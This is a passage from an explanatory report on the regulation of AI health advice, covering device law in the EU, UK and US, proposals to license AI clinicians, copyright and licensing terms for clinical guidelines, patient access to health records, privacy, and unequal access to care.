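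The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation, quality management and incident reporting. The high-risk category mainly covers AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and some specific uses such as emergency triage. This is narrower than the R Street Institute's description, which treats personalised health advice in general as high-risk under the Act. The Act set August 2027 as the deadline for medical devices to comply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

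The EU is also changing its liability law. A new directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient would then have less need to argue that it is one.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device regulations that date from 2002. Software that recommends treatment for a particular patient generally counts as a device under these regulations, and the symptom-checking tool planned for the NHS App probably would too. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

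### Where to draw the line

Critics of the US rules object that software advising patients faces very different requirements from software advising clinicians, even though both can do the same calculation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Singer (2026) argue in *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI* that the intended-use rule encourages developers to make their products less useful. A company that limits its app to general wellness advice avoids FDA oversight, while one that tells people what the advice means for them risks a slow and expensive review. They also note that 92 million Americans live in areas with too few primary care providers.

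There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the "guinea pig". The rule also treats ChatGPT more leniently than a specialised product that might be safer.

But the same calculation can be more or less safe depending on who reads the advice. Paul's doctor can see that he has started an antibiotic and knows why it matters, while Paul, like many of the Oxford participants, might not think to mention it. Specific advice can also do more harm than general advice when it is wrong, as Bowen Wan's parents allege. Gardner and Singer assume that developers could safely give more personal guidance, but few trials have tested this. Involving a clinician doesn't guarantee good decisions, though, as the Kenyan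 trial showed.

The R Street Institute also argues that the First Amendment protects health information from a chatbot, because giving it is speech, not the practice of medicine. The institute cites *Hines v. Pardue*, in which a court rejected a Texas rule that stopped a veterinarian from giving advice online without first examining the animal. Courts would still handle harmful advice under existing law.

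This argument is strongest for the explainer, since government restrictions on accurate accounts of public guidelines would keep useful information from people. It is weaker for a system that issues a prescription, which is an action with legal effect. The patient's adviser falls between the two. *Hines* also concerned a trained veterinarian, so it does not settle what protection a chatbot should have. Device review is meant to prevent an injury to Paul, while courts can compensate him after one has happened.

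Others think the FDA has already loosened its rules too far. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA permission under the old guidance can now reach clinics without it. They are also concerned about agents that work alone and call a doctor only for difficult cases, which leaves the doctor unaware of any problem the agent doesn't refer. Such a system is safe only if the AI recognises when it needs help, and ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings were a poor guide to that.

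The January guidance directly causes only part of this risk. It relaxed the rules for tools that advise professionals, but agents that treat patients directly are still regulated as devices. For those agents, the question is whether the FDA enforces its existing rules. Goodman and Morgan welcome the prospect of easier access to care and don't call for a ban. They want independent research on agents and on how AI hands patients over to doctors, which would require companies to share their data.

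A third group would license AI much as states license clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, which Bergman explained to Penn LDI. For an AI system to provide primary care at a rural clinic, for example, it would have to go through these steps:

1. It scores at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and passes any relevant specialist exams.
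2. It treats a set number of patients at the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing the cases.
3. It receives a licence for specific tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing without a clinician.
4. It renews the licence every year or two and remains under monitoring.

Congress would create a federal office to run the system, funded by developer fees. States would have to accept the office's judgement of an AI's competence but could still set rules on supervision and on what the AI may do. This would avoid a different test in each of the 50 states, and it suits a general model better than a separate device review for every task. The FDA's competency assessment uses some of the same ideas but stays within device law.

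The exams would probably contribute least. Bressman, who also supports licensing, says passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, and the Oxford results support this.

Supervised practice is a better test, but it would have to be long. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 cases and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an AI system that handled a million visits could make 3,000 serious errors, many more than a human doctor, who sees far fewer patients. Regulators would also have to decide when an updated model needs to qualify again, a question that doesn't arise with human doctors.

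Gardner and Singer would object that licensing helped cause the shortage of clinicians, and that doctors may use safety rules to keep out competition. Bergman argues that AI can greatly expand the supply of care only if it handles some cases with little or no supervision, and that licensing is a way to allow this. Both sides want patients to have more access to care, but they disagree about whether an AI system should have to perform well in supervised practice before it treats patients without supervision.

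## Access to guideline texts, health records and the tools themselves

A developer who has complied with medical device law still needs permission to use the guidelines, and patients still have to get their records into the tool. Some of the people who could benefit most from a personal protocol can't get the tool or the care it recommends.

Anyone can register and read NCCN's cancer guidelines online, but a 2025 version of NCCN's *End-User License Agreement* forbids people to copy or scrape them, or to use them "as an input to" AI software, without written agreement. The ban also covers developing, training and testing AI. Clinicians may consult the guidelines when treating patients, as long as they use their own judgement. NCCN also disclaims any application of its guidelines to a specific patient's care, which a personal protocol would require.

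The agreement also covers NCCN's patient booklets. A woman with breast cancer who pasted a page of one into ChatGPT to ask what it meant for her would apparently break the terms, though NCCN is unlikely to pursue her. NCCN can change these terms at any time, so developers need to check the current version. In September 2026, NCCN's *Terms of Use* for a related website still prohibited scraping and data mining without written consent.

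In November 2025 NCCN licensed the same guidelines to OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* reports that hundreds of thousands of US physicians were already using the tool every day. They will be able to ask about cancer treatment in ordinary language and follow links to NCCN's text. OpenEvidence has similar partnerships with the American Diabetes Association and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

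An oncologist can therefore ask an AI system about an NCCN guideline, but the patient is not allowed to put the same guideline into a chatbot. However, NCCN allows some patient-facing tools. A May 2025 list in NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* includes Outcomes4Me, which makes an app for people with cancer, as well as insurers and the record-software companies Epic and Oracle.

### How other bodies' terms compare

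The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which also writes cancer guidelines, prohibits people in its *Terms of Use* (2025) from using AI tools to analyse its content or generate output from it, and from uploading it to a chatbot. ASCO has worked with Google Cloud on an AI tool for searching its guidelines, a tool its chief executive discusses in The Cancer Letter's *Cliff Hudis on how AI in cancer care is “inevitable”* (2025). People at the society's 2025 annual meeting could try its AI Guidelines Assistant, according to The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*.

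NICE's standard licence lets people in the UK reuse its guidance free of charge, even in commercial products, but excludes AI. For AI, NICE requires a signed agreement and charges a fee for international use. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Copyright, Licensing and Permissions* has no special rule for AI. Anyone may copy, translate or adapt most WHO publications for non-commercial purposes if they credit WHO and release any adaptation under a similar licence.

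| Guideline body | Use with AI | Use in a commercial product without AI |
|---|---|---|
| NCCN | Written agreement needed | Written agreement needed |
| ASCO | Prohibited under the standard terms | Prohibited under the standard terms |
| NICE | Signed licence needed, with a fee for international use | Free in the UK, with conditions |
| WHO | No specific rule | Permission needed |

Google's researchers suggested that a clinic in a poorer country could run AMIE on WHO guidelines. A public clinic could probably do this without permission, while a company selling the service would need the WHO's permission. Open licences leave some doubt, though, because most of them predate generative AI. Kochetkov (2025) argues that the law in the US, China, the EU and the UK has significant gaps on using copyrighted and openly licensed research to train AI.

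Developers can use most CDC guidance without a licence, because works that US government employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the US. This makes it a tempting source for a small company, even though many paediatricians no longer trust the CDC's vaccine advice.

### What copyright covers and what a contract adds

Copyright protects how a guideline is expressed, including its wording, its diagrams and sometimes its choice and arrangement of material, but not the facts, ideas or methods it contains. Nobody owns the finding that statins reduce cardiovascular events. A programmer can write a rule that checks whether a patient is between 40 and 75 and has a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, whoever first recommended that threshold.

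Facts and expression are harder to separate in a whole guideline. A decision tree that reproduces hundreds of a panel's choices in the same order might copy a protected arrangement, even if the programmer rewrote every sentence. Retrieval systems store copies of the text whether or not their answers quote it, so their developers need permission or a legal exception. AMIE, for example, reads entire documents.

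In the US, the main exception to copyright is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a legal research start-up that had trained its search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Guidelines resemble those summaries because in both cases experts condense material that others can read into something more useful. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted fair use defences from companies that trained language models on books.

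NCCN's deal with OpenEvidence could help it in such a case, because a body that already sells licences for AI use can more easily argue that unlicensed use costs it money.

A contract binds only those who accept it, but it can forbid things that copyright allows. NCCN's agreement bars users from "processing" its text, which could include extracting facts that copyright doesn't protect. A developer who found the same facts in published trials would not break the agreement. Some countries limit what contracts can forbid. In the UK, a contract can't stop researchers who have lawful access to a text from copying it for computer analysis in non-commercial research.

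NCCN also bars users from claiming that modified content is based on its guidelines. The FDA advises that software should identify the guideline behind each recommendation so that a doctor can check it, but a developer bound by NCCN's agreement would need a licence to follow that advice. NICE, by contrast, requires a credit for ordinary reuse, even when a product uses its content without displaying it.

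In August 2026 the advocacy group PatientRightsAdvocate.org sued the AMA over its copyright in the codes that US doctors use to bill for procedures. The group argues that codes required by law should be freely available (Parduhn, 2026, *Health advocacy group sues AMA to make billing codes public*). This argument would apply less directly to guidelines, because doctors have no general legal duty to follow them. But a protocol system that books procedures or estimates their cost may also need the codes.

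### Why guideline bodies want control

Guidelines are expensive to write. NCCN says its own take "significant time and expense". Licence fees can help pay for this work and make a guideline body less dependent on money from drug companies. NICE mentions a fee only for international use, so income can't be its main reason for controlling AI use in the UK.

Concern for accuracy better explains the limits on rewording guidelines. NICE's ordinary licence forbids changing the wording or structure of individual recommendations, and NCCN checks the clinical accuracy of material that reuses its content. The tests of automatic conversion support this caution, since missing details were the most common error. But a personal protocol has to reword recommendations so that patients can understand them. Showing the original recommendation beside the plain version would let readers compare the two.

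The guideline bodies also want to prevent people from using old copies. NICE supplies its content for AI products through an application programming interface (API), which lets software fetch the current text. NICE's *Appendix B* requires licensees to refresh stored pages at least once every 24 hours, update them immediately if NICE asks, and report on this every month. NCCN notifies its licensees of changes. A developer who scraped a guideline once would get none of these updates.

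These are good reasons for requiring a licence, but refusing access can also make advice less accurate. A general chatbot without a licence for NCCN's guidelines still answers questions about cancer, using what it learned in training or finds elsewhere. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, models followed NICE's guidelines much more closely when they could retrieve the text. Nobody appears to have measured how much licensing restrictions affect the advice patients receive.

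The ban on testing is harder to defend. Several research teams have scored AI cancer advice against NCCN guidelines, and under the 2025 terms, such studies need NCCN's consent. NCCN, which sells licences to AI companies, would then decide who may check those companies' products against its text. There is no sign that NCCN has refused permission to avoid bad publicity, but a free licence for independent research would remove the concern at little cost.

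Licensing is also harder for patients with several diseases. A plan for the 79-year-old woman could require agreements with five guideline bodies. Even a British plan for one disease could involve several owners. NICE can't license the British National Formulary, which gives drug doses, or Clinical Knowledge Summaries, its short guides for primary care, so it refers developers to a publisher for the formulary and a software company for the summaries. Google can afford these negotiations more easily than a hospital team or a volunteer.

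### Getting records into a tool

A licensed guideline is of little use without the patient's data. US law gives patients several ways to get it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, entitles them to a copy of their records, normally within 30 days. The copy may be a long PDF that software has to extract the data from.

A direct connection is faster. Federal rules require certified record software, which most US hospitals and clinics use, to let patients send their data to an app of their choice. The software uses a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). If Paul wanted to connect his clinic's records to an AI tool, the process would usually go like this:

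1. He finds the clinic in the app and logs in to its patient portal.
2. The portal asks him to approve the data that the app wants, such as medicines and laboratory results.
3. The portal issues a digital key, so the app can fetch the data without learning his password.
4. The app requests each type of data and receives it in the standard format.

ChatGPT's health section now lets US adults connect their medical records and lab results, according to Flinn (2026) in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*.

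Since 2021, federal rules have also prohibited "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. A software company that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and a hospital can lose some Medicare payments. The rules have exceptions, such as to protect privacy or prevent harm, but a clinic couldn't refuse Paul's request just because it disliked the chatbot he chose.

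Paul would have to repeat these steps for every clinic and hospital that had treated him. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a national system for exchanging records that began operating in December 2023, is meant to make this unnecessary. A patient can prove their identity once and have an app search for their records across connected networks. But not every provider takes part, and the networks can fail to find a patient who has moved or changed their name.

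### What the records leave out

Even a completely downloaded health record can be missing information or out of date. At least four of the 79-year-old's 12 drugs (aspirin, naproxen, omeprazole, and calcium with vitamin D) are available without a prescription in the US. If she buys her own aspirin and naproxen, both may be missing from her record, and software that relies on it would then miss the risk of bleeding. The record could also list a drug that she stopped taking months ago. Home blood pressure readings are often missing, and scans may be included only as written reports.

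Outdated entries cause a different kind of error. If Paul gave up smoking but his record still listed him as a smoker, the software would keep recommending a statin even though he no longer met the Task Force's criteria.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health organisations. Of the nearly 23,000 who had read at least one of their own medical notes, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Only about a fifth of the people invited replied, and those who had found mistakes may have been more likely to do so. Some may also have misunderstood a correct entry. Even a much lower rate would still be a problem for software that treats every entry as true.

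Language models may not catch these mistakes. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes a study in which models tended to accept false health claims, especially when the claims appeared in realistic clinical notes. An error could pass from a note into a hospital discharge summary and then into a care plan.

A tool can reduce the danger by showing the patient the facts it will use and asking about those that would change the recommendation. For Paul, these would include his smoking, his latest blood pressure and any medicines he buys himself. This takes a minute or two, but it depends on him noticing errors. He can easily correct his smoking status, but he probably wouldn't understand a diagnosis code well enough to see that it was wrong.

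### Privacy outside the clinic

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't apply to a consumer app that a patient has chosen. A clinic must protect a patient's cholesterol result under HIPAA, but once the patient sends a copy to such an app, the law no longer covers that copy. If the clinic buys the app and offers it to the patient, the developer normally has to sign a contract and follow HIPAA.

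Other laws cover part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and many health apps must notify users if someone obtains their data without authorisation. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug discount company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers without properly telling the users. Some states have stricter rules. Washington, for example, requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what its service needs. In the EU and the UK, health data have special legal protection whether a hospital or an app company holds them.

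Much therefore depends on the company's own terms. Digital Health Insights reports that specialised health chatbots keep medical data separate from other data. That is a useful safeguard, but patients can't easily check that this happens, and a company can change its terms.

Flinn describes free programs that patients have built to explain laboratory results, track tumour markers or rank possible drugs based on a patient's genetic findings. Many are on GitHub and Hugging Face, websites where developers share software and AI models, and people without technical training use some of them. The FDA has cleared none of these programs. Hugging Face has had a security incident, though Flinn does not report that it exposed any patient's records.

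Patients, clinicians, technologists and ethicists are writing *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* to help people use these products safely. Digital Health Insights reports that an early draft advises against entering information that identifies a person. Paul could follow this advice by typing in his age, blood pressure and cholesterol without his name, but not if he connected his medical records, which a detailed protocol would need. The draft also advises against using chatbots in emergencies or to calculate doses, and recommends them for preparing questions and getting explanations in plain language.

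### Who can get the tools

In mid-March 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, Anthropic's health features required a Claude subscription, Amazon's health agent was limited to Prime members, and Microsoft's Copilot Health and ChatGPT Health had waiting lists. Access has widened since then, particularly with OpenAI's release to US adults in July. It remains uneven between countries, and people in the UK are still waiting for the full version of the NHS App.

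People who can't get a specialised product can still ask an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI reported that 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness by March, and more than 300 million by July. Most of them presumably used the general product, without connected records or a licensed guideline.

The lower use among poorer and older Americans in the Pew poll doesn't show that price kept them away, since they may have been less interested in the technology or less comfortable with it.

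Healthcare providers also differ in what they can afford. ACCC's *The Evolving AI Landscape in Cancer Care* (2025), an account of an NCCN summit, reports participants' concern that the cost of AI tools could widen the gap between small cancer centres and large hospitals. Running a model can be cheap, as it was in the Kenyan clinics, but the cost of checking a complex algorithm before use is a much greater obstacle for a small hospital.

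Language also limits access. A chatbot can translate a plan in seconds, which could help the roughly 8% of US residents who do not speak English very well. They would have more difficulty checking the translation, because the guideline behind it is usually in English. Even when a WHO guideline has been translated, the WHO requires the translator to state that the original English edition is the authoritative one, so a patient who can't read English can't check the plan against the authoritative text.

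### Care that the patient cannot get

A guideline can also recommend care that isn't available where the patient lives. For example, most women with early breast cancer need radiotherapy after surgery to remove only the tumour. If the nearest radiotherapy machine is in another country, removing the whole breast may be safer. A system given only the standard guideline and the woman's records could recommend removing only the tumour, even though she couldn't get the radiotherapy that should follow.

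Some guideline bodies write versions for these settings. The NCCN Framework describes appropriate treatment at four levels of resources, from "basic" to the full guideline. The ASCO Post's *NCCN 2026 Annual Conference Prepares Cancer Care Providers Worldwide* mentions adaptations for Sub-Saharan Africa, which NCCN produced with the African Cancer Coalition and the American Cancer Society, and others for the Middle East and North Africa. A developer could build these levels into a protocol, along with a list of the tests and drugs each hospital can provide. NCCN's 2025 restrictions on AI also cover the Framework, so the developer would first need a licence.

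A lack of resources also limits care in rich countries. The 79-year-old may struggle to pay for her 12 drugs, and may have no lung rehabilitation programme nearby or no way to get to one. To produce a useful plan, an AI tool would ask about these problems before listing the referral, and would offer an alternative such as exercises at home.

A small change in Paul's risk could change what he pays for treatment. US law requires most private insurers to cover preventive services with a Task Force grade of A or B at no cost to the patient, but not those with a C. Paul qualifies for the B recommendation, so his insurer would normally have to cover a suitable statin in full. With the slightly lower blood pressure reading that puts him under the C recommendation, he might have to pay part of the cost. Generic statins are cheap, so this probably wouldn't change his decision, but it could for a more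 expensive service.

Most plans also depend on a clinician who can act on them. Paul may be able to buy his own cholesterol test, but he needs a licensed prescriber for the statin, except under special arrangements such as Utah's pilots. This is a serious obstacle in areas with too few primary care providers, where a patient-facing tool may help people recognise they need treatment without giving them a way to get it.

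Flinn reports on Joel Granoff, a healthcare consultant in Texas whose first prostate biopsy found no cancer, although a scan showed a suspicious area. His doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave ChatGPT his imaging, his reports and a chart of where the samples came from, and it replied that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. He now has several serious conditions, including prostate cancer. ChatGPT could give him a reason to question the result, but he still needed a doctor to investigate. He also had his full records, experience as a technology executive and the confidence to challenge medical advice, which many patients lack.

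AI can help with some of the practical obstacles. Peter Yang, a former technology product manager, used it when doctors found a new mass in the chest of his mother, who had already had breast cancer three times. Flinn reports that Yang found it most useful for working out which referrals she needed, which hospital department to call and how to fill in the forms, though he had expected it to help most with researching the disease.
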